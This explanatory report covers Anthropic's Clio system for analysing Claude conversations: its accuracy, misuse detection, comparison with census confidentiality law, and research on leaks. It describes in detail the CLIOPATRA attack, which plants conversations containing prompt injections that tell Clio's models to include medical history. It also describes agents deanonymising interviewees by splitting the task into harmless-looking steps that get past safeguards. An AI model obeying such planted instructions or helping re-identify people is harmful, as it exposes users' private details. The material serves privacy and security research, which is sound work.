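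A large sample produces thousands of clusters, so Clio's last step is to arrange them in a hierarchy. It sorts the clusters into batches of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each batch. Claude then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to one category, and renames each category to match its contents. Clio repeats this until only a few dozen categories remain at the top. An analyst might open "Help with professional communication", then "Advise on problems at work", then the cluster that contains the driver's letter. For a researcher, the hierarchy ends there, and the driver's conversation appears only as part of the cluster's count.

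### How often Clio gets the topic right

Tamkin and colleagues first had people check the stages separately. The first two checks used 200 conversations, half of them ordinary and half flagged by Anthropic's misuse detectors.

| What reviewers checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 200 conversations | 96% accurate |
| Claude's ratings of how harmful a conversation was | The same 200 | Correlation of 0.84 with human ratings |
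| Cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% accurate for ordinary material, 96% for flagged material |
| Placement of conversations in clusters | 5,904 placements | About 3% didn't clearly belong |
| Titles of broader categories | 183 categories | 97% accurate |

The summaries failed mostly on long conversations that covered several subjects. The model left out some of the requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. Misplaced conversations tended to end up in a related cluster, such as a question about a company's shares in a cluster about business case studies.

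In a second test, the researchers ran the stages together on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude generated narrower topics within each and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these without access to the categories, then used the list of 20 to assign each cluster to a category. It put 94 percent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 percent for Georgian to 95.4 percent for English.

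On 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, Clio's accuracy was 84 percent. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to deal with such material worsened both the test conversations and the summaries. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Real conversations are harder to sort than the test conversations. Claude both wrote and summarised the test conversations, each of which started from a single narrow topic, and Clio received the correct list of categories at the end. When Clio had to invent the categories itself, the results were mostly sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The categories were also large, averaging almost a thousand conversations each, so the 94 percent figure is weak evidence of how well Clio handles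 topics that only a few dozen people raise. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that rare subjects are the ones k-means is most likely to group badly.

All of these tests date from 2024, and apart from the harm ratings they covered only what conversations were about. In 2026 Anthropic warned against citing the accuracy figures as evidence for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original study didn't test. It still used the 2024 figure of 3 percent to estimate the share of conversations that don't fit their cluster's description well.

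### Finding misuse

In late September 2024, Clio produced a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same subject. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found an automated spam network, and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic removed these accounts for coordinating, since it generally doesn't close an account over a single piece of explicit content. A third cluster led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught some operations that a search for matching text would have missed.

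Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations where the model did so. Before the US election that November, Claude judged whether each conversation related to American politics or voting, and Clio grouped the ones that did. Much of this activity was harmless. Most of what Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

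Clio can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for possible misuse. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. For each cluster, the researchers compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed pointed to specific faults:

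- The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs, probably because a CV is full of personal details and resembles an attempt to track someone.
- They wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.
- They often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material.
- They flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

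The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so each "miss" is a disagreement between two automated systems. Claude may also have refused a request that the classifiers did not flag.

Clio is poorly suited to finding one person planning serious harm, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic combines it with other methods, and *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits Clio, the classifiers and a second summarising technique with helping staff find and ban the accounts behind several operations. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every method of detection.

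### From a cluster back to an account

The safety version of Clio, which lets authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts, skips the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy rating. A minimum size would hide a scam run from three accounts, and the privacy rating could remove details that staff need.

A member of the Trust and Safety team might start by noticing a cluster titled "incite hateful behavior", an example from Tamkin and colleagues. The team can then identify the accounts involved. A small number of designated reviewers may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules, in a secure environment, and the company may close the accounts. Clio's clusters alone don't trigger any automatic penalty. At the 3 percent error rate, about 30 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 wouldn't belong there, and an automatic ban would hit the people who wrote them. The safety version also covers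 some traffic from developers who build on Claude, which the published research leaves out, but it excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

Staff who use the research version of Clio can't see the conversations, but Anthropic still has them. Clio processes them in a restricted environment, and the few employees with access to that environment can open the individual records in a cluster. The difference between the two versions is therefore a set of permissions.

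Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that when a research run finds a cluster about forbidden activity, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. Those data don't name any accounts, but the team could look for the same pattern with its own version of Clio. Anthropic's *Who can view my conversations?* adds that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its classifiers.

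Nothing in the bus driver's letter would justify opening her account. But the classifiers flagged job seekers for sharing their own details, and she has also told Claude her employer's name and her medical history. If a classifier flagged her by mistake, a reviewer might read the whole conversation.

### Census answers can't be used this way

The Census Bureau also keeps its original records, and some of its staff can read them. But *Title 13* of the U.S. Code allows officials to use census answers only for statistics, and allows only sworn staff to examine individual reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) defines statistical purposes as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. It adds that nobody may use a person's census report as evidence in court without that person's consent. The oath of confidentiality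 lasts for life, and the Census Bureau's *Title 13, U.S. Code* lists maximum penalties of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for breaking it. Presidents have repeated the promise publicly. In a 1990 proclamation quoted by the Brennan Center, George H. W. Bush ruled out using individual answers for taxation, investigation or immigration control.

Suppose a census form lists twelve people in a flat licensed for four. The Bureau can count all twelve, but it can't tell the housing inspector. The inspector may read the published tables and might notice that the block is crowded, but the law forbids tracing the tables back to the form. Anthropic's safety team, by contrast, examines Clio's clusters in order to trace them back to accounts.

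A privacy method can achieve different things for census respondents and Claude users. Title 13 protects respondents from the Census Bureau, so the remaining danger is mostly that an outsider will work something out from the tables, which a privacy method can make harder. Claude users also have to consider what Anthropic may do with their conversations. Anthropic's own policies and contracts set most of the limits on its safety team, and the company can revise its policies, whereas only Congress can change Title 13.

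A statistics-only rule for AI companies would remove that danger, but it would also seriously limit their ability to stop abuse. Anthropic could have published that someone was using Claude to mass-produce spam, but it couldn't have closed the accounts. A company could still promise to follow the rule for research runs alone. It would then have to make sure that a cluster found in research never prompted anyone to look for the people in it.

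### How much private detail gets through

Clio coarsens data by removing names, writing general descriptions and combining clusters into broader categories. It suppresses small groups and descriptions with low privacy scores. It adds no noise to its counts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy rules may hide some important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations. The missing concerns are those of people who raise subjects that few others do.

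The Census Bureau can decide in advance that every age in a table will appear in a five-year band, and then check that it does. Clio's coarsening instead depends on a language model's judgement, sentence by sentence, of what is identifying. The model can easily follow an instruction to omit names, but it may miss that a job, an illness and an unusual request together point to one person.

Tamkin and colleagues therefore measured how much private information remained after each stage, using 5,000 conversations and the same 1-to-5 rating. About 10 percent of the original conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first model summarised them, the share fell to about 1.5 percent, or roughly 75 summaries. Almost every cluster description scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower. Research analysts see only these descriptions.

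The number of clusters tested limits how much the last result can prove. The paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, which would make about 50 clusters here. Finding no problem in 50 clusters is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Another table in the paper lists 25,000 conversations for the privacy tests, which would mean about 250 clusters and an upper bound on the failure rate of just over 1 percent.

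The result also depends on the model that does the rating. The researchers tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had altered to include invented private details such as names, addresses or financial information. It classified 98 percent correctly. But a planted name is easier to detect than a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone. The model also receives only the finished title and description, so it cannot distinguish a phrase that came from one person's chat from one that came from hundreds. Because Clio uses this rating both to filter its results and to measure its success, any private information the model misses gets past the filter and is left out of the statistics. Tamkin and colleagues mention the risk that several stages will make the same mistake.

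Tests of this kind don't guarantee privacy. Unlike differential privacy, Clio doesn't limit how much one conversation can change the published result. In a cluster of 100 conversations, the model that writes the description reads 50 of the summaries, so it has an even chance of reading the driver's, and nothing limits how much her summary can influence the wording. Randomness gives her some protection, because an outsider can't be sure that her conversation was sampled, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. But nobody has measured that protection, so it can't be expressed as an epsilon.

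Clio's minimum cluster size helps hide a user among others, but this protection depends on the other accounts in the cluster belonging to unrelated people. An attacker who plants conversations can supply some of those accounts.

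## The planted-conversation attack on Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can supply every account in a cluster except the victim's, so that the cluster's published description reveals facts about the victim. The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using medical chats invented by a language model. Kairouz also co-wrote a rival Google system that adds noise.

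### Forty-nine accounts and one patient

Suppose a dispatcher at the bus company knows that the driver from the last section wants shorter routes because of her health, and wants to find out what is wrong with her. He opens 49 Claude accounts and sends a short chat from each about asking an employer for shorter driving routes. If Clio samples these chats and hers, it may well put them in the same group because their summaries are so similar. The group would then have 50 members, and if Clio's minimum is 50, it would write a description of the group.

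The dispatcher's chats also contain prompt injections, which are text meant for the models inside Clio. They work because a language model can mistake a sentence in the material it is reading for an instruction. Part of the text tells the model that describes the group to include any medical history it finds, and the rest is there to get that instruction through Clio's first summary unaltered. Only one of the 50 chats contains medical history, so if the description mentions multiple sclerosis, the dispatcher knows whose illness it is.

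If the driver's chat lands in another group, the attacker's group has only 49 members and Clio drops it. The attacker then finds no cluster that matches his planted chats, so he knows he has learned nothing.

Apart from the prompt injection, the method is old. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, pointed out that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against someone who can add members to a group. The attacker needs a rough idea of the minimum. Annamalai and colleagues set it at 50 and argue that readers of the original Clio paper could work it out, because the smallest cluster visible in its screenshots has 51 conversations.

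### One hundred invented patients

The team took 100 patient profiles from an artificial medical database covering 47 diseases and had Claude write a realistic chat for each. Every chat gave the patient's age, gender, symptoms and a disease from the patient's medical history. The team then hid the chats, one at a time, among 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to pick the right disease from the list of 47. For comparison, Claude guessed from the same facts without any output from Clio and was correct for 22 of the 100 patients.

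Anthropic had retired one of the models that Clio originally used, so the team ran the Claude version with Claude Haiku 3 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also built versions with Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google) and LLaMA (Meta).

| Models running Clio | Disease still in the first summary | Planted chats joined the target's | Correct when the attacker always answers | Answers when the attacker may abstain | Of these, correct |
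|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73 | 89 | 81 | 65 | 64 |
| Gemma | 39 | 46 | 44 | 19 | 19 |
| LLaMA | 51 | 52 | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude | 49 | 43 | 39 | 17 | 17 |

The Claude version protected patients best, probably because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. But the first summary still named the disease in about half the chats. Clio's ban on proper nouns doesn't cover most disease names.

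The 39 percent success rate for the Claude version includes many correct guesses, since an attacker who must always answer has to guess when Clio reveals nothing. The attacker who could abstain answered for only 17 patients and was right every time. Guessing alone would have been right for four of those 17 and for 18 of the other 83, so most of the remaining correct answers in the 39 percent are probably guesses. The guessing baseline also depends on preparation. When the team gave the guesser worked examples, it got 36 patients right. A simpler form of the attack, which searches the descriptions for matching words, then beat the guesser by 8 percentage points on the Claude version instead of 12.

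Annamalai and colleagues write that an attacker who sometimes abstains can be "absolutely confident" in the answers, but 17 correct answers out of 17 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16 percent. Every target's chat was also in the data, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an attacker would mistake someone else's illness for the target's. If the bus driver had never mentioned her health to Claude but another driver had, the dispatcher could read the other driver's illness as hers.

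The invented chats probably made the attack easier, because each one put the known facts and the secret in a single short message. To show that real chats are similar, the team prints excerpts from medical chats in WildChat, but these excerpts describe symptoms more often than a diagnosed disease.

A smaller test used programmers' chats instead of patients'. Each of the 100 chats contained a request for an app, a company's name and its API key, a secret code that gives software access to an online service. The attacker knew the company and the type of app, and recovered the key in 56 cases. Nobody could have guessed a random 24-character key, so all 56 came from Clio's output. However, the chats also contained an instruction to Claude to keep the key exactly as written, which may have made the first summary more likely to include it.

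### Larger samples

Anthropic runs Clio on far more than 1,000 conversations. To see what happens as the sample grows, the team gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one and let the attacker abstain. With the Claude models, the attack exposed:

| Conversations analysed | Targets exposed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

A larger sample contains more genuine medical chats, so the target's summary is more likely to be grouped with those than with the planted ones. Even without Clio, an attacker who knows five symptoms can guess the disease correctly about half the time. At 100,000 conversations, the attack therefore raised the chance of a correct guess from roughly even to near certainty for two people in a hundred.

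The studies that Anthropic ran for outside researchers in 2026 covered about 250,000 conversations each. If the decline continued at the same rate, the attack would expose about one target in a hundred at that size, although two successes are too few for a reliable projection. The model also matters. At 100,000 conversations, the planted chats still joined 36 of the 100 targets in the Qwen version, compared with 5 in the Claude version.

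These figures are shares of the people an attacker targets, not of all users. Each new target needs its own set of planted chats, and the team has not tested whether one attacker could target many people at once. But it considers Clio inherently unsafe for samples of 1,000 or 10,000.

### Why the privacy rating missed every leak

The main experiment left out Clio's last safeguard, the privacy rating. The team tested it separately on 163 descriptions, taken from all four versions of Clio, from which the attacker had extracted the correct disease. The rating model gave none of them a 1 or a 2, the scores that make Clio remove a description, and gave more than half a perfect 5. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rater for all four versions did not help.

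These descriptions were not disguised and mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms. The rating model explained that they contained no names or places, that age and gender are common facts, and that the medical details were generic.

The model was right by the standard Anthropic gave it, since thousands of women in their forties have had a kidney infection. The description identifies one of them only to someone who knows that the other 49 members of the cluster are fake, which the text doesn't reveal. A more capable rater would face the same problem. To catch the attack, Clio would have to check the accounts behind a cluster as well as its description.

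### Strings that a filter can catch

Descriptions can also expose people without an attacker, when the software copies a phone number or email address from a chat. To test how often this happens, Mehta (2026, *CanaryBench*) hid invented contact details and unusual phrases in 60 percent of 3,000 artificial conversations. The software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting a few of its conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained hidden strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

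Mehta then applied two simple fixes together, dropping every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or one of the hidden strings. The leaks fell to zero. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the 22 missing ones held only about 7 percent of the hidden strings, so they must have been small. As in the census, the loss fell on small groups, in this case topics that few people raised.

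The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filter included patterns designed for the strings Mehta hid. Mehta also didn't test the two fixes separately or run Clio itself, which writes descriptions instead of quoting users. The study still shows that a company should never publish quotations from its users' chats, and that pattern filters are an easy way to catch the most obvious mistakes.

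Neither fix would stop the attack on Clio. A filter that looks for patterns such as phone numbers would miss "kidney infection," and a single attacker could supply 24 of the 25 conversations needed to reach the minimum. Mehta acknowledges that the minimum counts conversations rather than people, and that filters miss descriptions that identify someone in ordinary words.

### Could anyone do this to real Claude users?

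In a threat model published in August 2026, Anthropic considers planted conversations and concludes that they are not a serious risk. It accepts much of what Annamalai and colleagues assume, including that the attacker knows how Clio works and has roughly the right instructions for its models. Anthropic's list of harms includes inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so the result of the attack would be a privacy violation by its own definition.

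Anthropic disputes that the attack is practical. It publishes the period a study covers only after the study is over, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question Clio would ask about them. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster that meets the minimum size, and get past automated checks and human reviewers. Anthropic concedes that this is possible, but judges the effort "far out of proportion to the reward".

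Annamalai and colleagues respond to the objection about sampling by planting more chats. In a set of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 planted chats ended up in the same cluster as the target's chat about as often as 49 did. But the model that writes a cluster's description reads only 50 of its summaries, so with 1,000 planted chats it would read the target's only about 5 percent of the time. The attacker would usually learn nothing, but could trust any answer they did get.

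Planting more chats doesn't make the target's conversation more likely to be sampled. Suppose Clio samples one conversation in a hundred. The dispatcher would need to plant about 4,900 chats for 49 of them to be selected on average, and the driver's chat would still have only a 1 percent chance of selection. If the attack worked on 2 percent of the targets whose chats were sampled, its overall chance of working on the driver would be one in 5,000.

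To get past reviewers, the team wrote a version of the attack whose cluster descriptions look like harmless research topics. At most about 15 percent of the descriptions mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms, yet the attacker's answers were still always correct. With the Claude models, the disguised version exposed 25 of the 100 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised version. With Gemma, the number fell from 37 to 13. The team did not show the descriptions to human reviewers. Anthropic staff read every cluster before sharing data from the 2026 studies, and they might have noticed something odd.

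Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports of abuse when discussing whether anyone would plant chats on this scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by rival companies to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators switched to another. Someone with a small fraction of that capacity could plant chats every day, so they wouldn't need to know when a study was sampling.

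The comparison has limits. A company that wants to copy Claude has far more to gain than a dispatcher who wants to know about one colleague. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), earlier campaigns sent traffic through the developer API and cloud platforms, and the 2026 studies excluded developer traffic. Anthropic recognised those campaigns partly by their repetitive prompts, and the safety version of Clio has caught accounts that sent near-identical messages. Planted chats would look similar, though the team varied the wording in the disguised version. Closing the accounts would protect the target only if Anthropic also removed the planted chats before publishing the results.

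An attacker's uncertainty about a study's question is a better defence than the paper allows. The team mainly attacked the standard question, which is what the user asked for. Chats written for that question might have no effect in a study of how users feel.

The effort required is the weaker part of Anthropic's argument, since 49 short chats take little work and an abusive former partner might badly want to know one fact. The low odds of success are much more convincing, at least for large public studies. They offer less protection in small internal runs, which Anthropic's threat model doesn't cover. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an outsider could plant the chats and a curious employee could read the descriptions.

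Anthropic's plan to raise the minimum number of users would make the attack harder. With a minimum of 500, the attacker would need 499 accounts, and the model writing the description would read the target's summary only one time in ten. But genuine topics raised by fewer than 500 people would also disappear.

Desfontaines thinks differential privacy may not be necessary for Clio in practice. He argued in March 2026 that Anthropic didn't share the data publicly, probably had reasonable security, and analysed only a sample. In August, Anthropic (2026) published the cluster data from its outside studies and said it hoped to expand the programme. Because of that publication, his first reason no longer applies to those studies, though the sampling still helps.

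Desfontaines's main complaint was about how Anthropic had justified its system. The 2024 paper didn't rely on any of these circumstances and presented Clio's design as protective in itself. Tamkin and colleagues considered that hostile users might hide misuse from Clio, but not that they might plant conversations to expose someone else. He wants companies that choose informal protections to explain why they don't need provable ones. The August threat model partly does this by describing the attacker and giving reasons for discounting the attack, but it doesn't quantify the attacker's chances of success.

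### A census attacker can't invent residents

Neither Anthropic nor Annamalai and colleagues report a real case of this attack. Researchers had likewise demonstrated a weakness in the Census Bureau's 2010 tables, but nobody could name a victim. The critics' strongest argument then was that an outsider couldn't tell which of the attack's matches were right. That argument is much weaker for Clio, because an attacker who finds the cluster missing knows not to guess.

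Outsiders also can't add records to a census. To fill a block with false neighbours, an attacker would have to get the Bureau to count dozens of people who don't exist, and the census happens only once every ten years. But anyone can open a chatbot account on any day, and companies want to make this easy.

Kifer and colleagues' calculations assume an attacker who knows every resident's record except one, which is hardly realistic for a census of more than 300 million people. But someone who wrote 49 of the 50 chats in a cluster knows all but one of them. Differential privacy is designed to limit what even that person can learn, and the same attack did much worse against a version of Google's noise-adding system.

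In other ways, the census is more exposed. A single reconstruction covers the whole country, whereas an attack on Clio has to start again for each target. The census attacker can also keep trying for decades, but chats have to be planted before Clio draws its sample.

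## Claude usage data opened to outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began letting outside researchers use Clio to study their own questions. It picked three groups it already knew: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. In August Anthropic made the data the groups had received available for anyone to download.

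Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats on Claude.ai. METR studied the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, only among users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. All the conversations came from free users and individual subscribers, not business customers or developers.

### What the researchers received

Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as how much control the user kept over the task. Clio counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and clusters the answers to open-ended ones, and the researchers never see the conversations.

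*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. The researchers asked 17 questions and received 891 clusters, each with its size, a description, and a breakdown by the answers to the other questions. Users directed the work in 72 percent of conversations, and about half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request. In Oxford's early results, users seemed more positive where Claude was warm. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

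Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the write-ups for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy, and anything that would help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to the descriptions of Clio, but the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. Anthropic kept more control over the data itself. Its staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing it, and edited or removed some:

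| Team | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most misuse clusters and cut only those describing how users got around its safeguards. In the Stanford data, the affected clusters were more than twice the average size, so these cuts, unlike census suppression, didn't fall on small groups. Clio's minimum cluster size had already removed the small groups, and the table doesn't include them.

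Shao and colleagues at Stanford describe the cuts differently. They write that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total, and that all their figures describe the rest. Their account implies that the Stanford data understate misuse in general, while Anthropic's implies that the data lack only the methods of evasion. Anyone using the data to estimate how often people misuse Claude would need to know which account is right.

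### Four harms and a motivated intruder

Anthropic published a threat model with the data. It counts four outcomes as harms:

- **Identity:** showing that a named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy
- **Attribute:** inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition
- **Small group:** learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable congregation
- **Organisation:** finding a company's unannounced product plans

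The attacker in the threat model is the "motivated intruder" from UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance, a competent person who wants to re-identify someone and will use any public resource. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works and what each study asked. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people could be enough for the intruder to succeed, even without singling out one of them. Anthropic would worry more about twenty people who want to end a relationship than about twenty who like swimming.

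Anthropic wants the published data to be anonymous, which matters legally because EU privacy law doesn't cover anonymous data. It takes its criteria from *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Data meet the criteria if they contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, nobody can match them to information about the same person held elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from them.

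The last criterion rests on the same comparison as differential privacy. To test whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data, the EDPB suggests producing a second release without his record and trying to draw the same conclusion from it. If the conclusion still follows, it is about people in general, like the one that raised the smoker's insurance premiums in Dwork's parable. The EDPB asks whether the two results differ significantly, whereas differential privacy quantifies the difference. The comparison would be awkward to run on Clio because two runs on identical conversations already give different clusters, so a change in the output might not come from removing John's record.

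### The hundredth conversation

Clio withholds any count that falls below the minimum number of users, but a reader can sometimes work it out from the published counts. In Anthropic's example, Claude has sorted a cluster of 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was. The published figures are 70 percent low and 29 percent medium, and the figure for high is withheld. Every conversation must have one of the three ratings, so exactly one user had high frustration.

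Rounding hides the size of the high group in larger clusters. In a cluster of 1,000 with the same whole percentages, the low group could have 695 to 705 members and the medium group 285 to 295, which leaves between zero and about 20 for the high group. Anthropic could also protect the small cluster by blanking a second figure, the medium one, as statistical agencies do, but readers would lose an accurate count of 29 conversations to hide one.

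Anthropic doesn't consider the recovered figure a harm unless it leads to one of the four outcomes on its list. The EDPB gives an example where subtraction exposes one engineer's salary. A company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. The sixth therefore earns €70,000, and colleagues know who that is. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic knows who the frustrated user is. That user's conversation arguably fails the first European criterion because it is the only one in its cluster with that rating, but the EDPB treats a failed criterion as a reason to investigate further and doesn't conclude from it alone that the data are personal.

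The Stanford data allow much more than one subtraction. The 17 questions make 136 possible pairs, and the team received tables that cross answers to one question with answers to another, all for the same conversations. Overlapping tables made the 2010 census reconstructable, and Anthropic's threat model doesn't discuss solving many of them together. An attacker might be able to rebuild some rows, each giving a country, a topic and a set of ratings, although Clio withholds small combinations. Linking a row to a name would be much harder than it was for the census, because marketing lists don't record details such as how polite someone was to Claude.

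### How well models can now name people from text

Anthropic has also published individual people's words, which have proved much easier to trace. In December 2025 it released 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with names and some other details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, using widely available models with web search. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li split the job into steps that each looked harmless. A month later, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection.

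Both studies chose scientists who had talked about their research, which leaves a public trail. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Even the verified matches rest on the researchers' judgement, since Anthropic hasn't said who took part.

Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, gathered public facts about them, and had a model write an invented interview for each, without direct identifiers. The best models identified 47 to 48 percent of them. The models also rated their own confidence, and in six of the fifteen set-ups tested, high-confidence answers were right 89 to 97 percent of the time. Unlike the census attacker, an intruder working from interviews can therefore use these ratings to judge fairly well which matches to trust.

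These people were easier to find than most because all of them had already described themselves online. The same goes for the 338 Hacker News users whom Lermen and colleagues tested, each of whom had linked to a LinkedIn profile before the researchers removed the link. The researchers' agent named 67 percent of these users, with nine in ten of its answers correct, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. Wen and Li warn against treating their own figures as a rate for the whole population.

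Removing names does little to stop such an agent. Wen and Li ran standard name-masking software on 143 of the interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of them. A job, a project and a rough date are often enough, and the software leaves all three in place. Rewriting the text to coarsen ordinary details as well as names works much better. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that models could trace to a person or a small set of co-authors. After name removal, three attacking models still succeeded on between 26 and 40 of them. After another model had found and blurred the combinations of details that identified people, they succeeded on between zero and seven, and the text kept about three-quarters of the information an analyst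 would want.

Chat logs are closer to what Clio analyzes. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. It correctly named one person from a group of at most twelve possible users, though the researchers say the test is too small to give a rate. They also tested the agent on search histories that AOL released in 2006. From 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, it worked out ten identities that the team could confirm.

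All of these attacks start from one person's words, which published clusters don't contain. An agent that reads "Write letters requesting workplace adjustments for health reasons" has nothing to search for. Clio's summaries of single conversations would be far more useful to it, since the bus driver's summary might still mention both her job and her illness, but those stay on Anthropic's servers. The intruder in Anthropic's threat model is therefore very capable but has little information to use. That holds only while every description stays general, because a single one that repeated a user's details could be enough to find that user.

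### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing, Anthropic gave the clusters and the threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London and asked it to re-identify users or otherwise violate the threat model. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and Anthropic offered more credits. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, $1,000 would cover between 250 and 1,000 searches for individuals. The lab re-identified nobody and found no violation.

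It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Many unrelated people were using the software, and the cluster's description included phrases distinctive to it. Grouping hides details unique to one member of a cluster, but not details all the members share. If they all used a company's internal tool, the description could reveal the company. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely, because a cluster needs many unrelated users and the studies excluded business customers. Employees who use personal accounts at work could still form such a group, though. Anthropic's main remedy is the planned increase in the minimum number of users. It will also change how Clio writes descriptions and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

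One capable team's failure over two weeks is good evidence that the clusters contain no easy identifications. But Anthropic defined what counted as a violation, and it revised the threat model after giving it to the lab. The published version cites the open-source finding as an example of something that isn't a harm in itself. The lab also started from finished clusters, so it couldn't test planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the pilot increases the threat from planted conversations, because outside researchers and their acquaintances can know a study's design in advance. Like the census tables, the data will stay public while re-identification tools improve. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier and recommends that publishers reassess their data periodically.

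### Descriptions that assume the worst

The Census Bureau's noise makes counts wrong by a known amount, while Clio's errors come from how Claude interprets the conversations. Anthropic published several pages of guidance on how those interpretations can mislead.

One problem is that Claude answers whatever question it gets. Anthropic gives the example of a study that asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary. If a study asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will likewise find a fault in every one, including those where nothing went wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable".

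The Stanford team rated how much was at stake in each task and found that 34 percent of conversations contained no task to rate. Of the rest, 56 percent involved consequential or high-stakes work. Anthropic's announcement reports this as "over half of Claude conversations", but 56 percent of the remaining 66 percent is about 37 percent of all conversations.

Clio's labels also exaggerate harm. Under its instructions, "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps staff looking for misuse. In a research study, the same instructions can lead Clio to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's title tends to fit its most worrying conversations, so the typical conversation is milder than the title.

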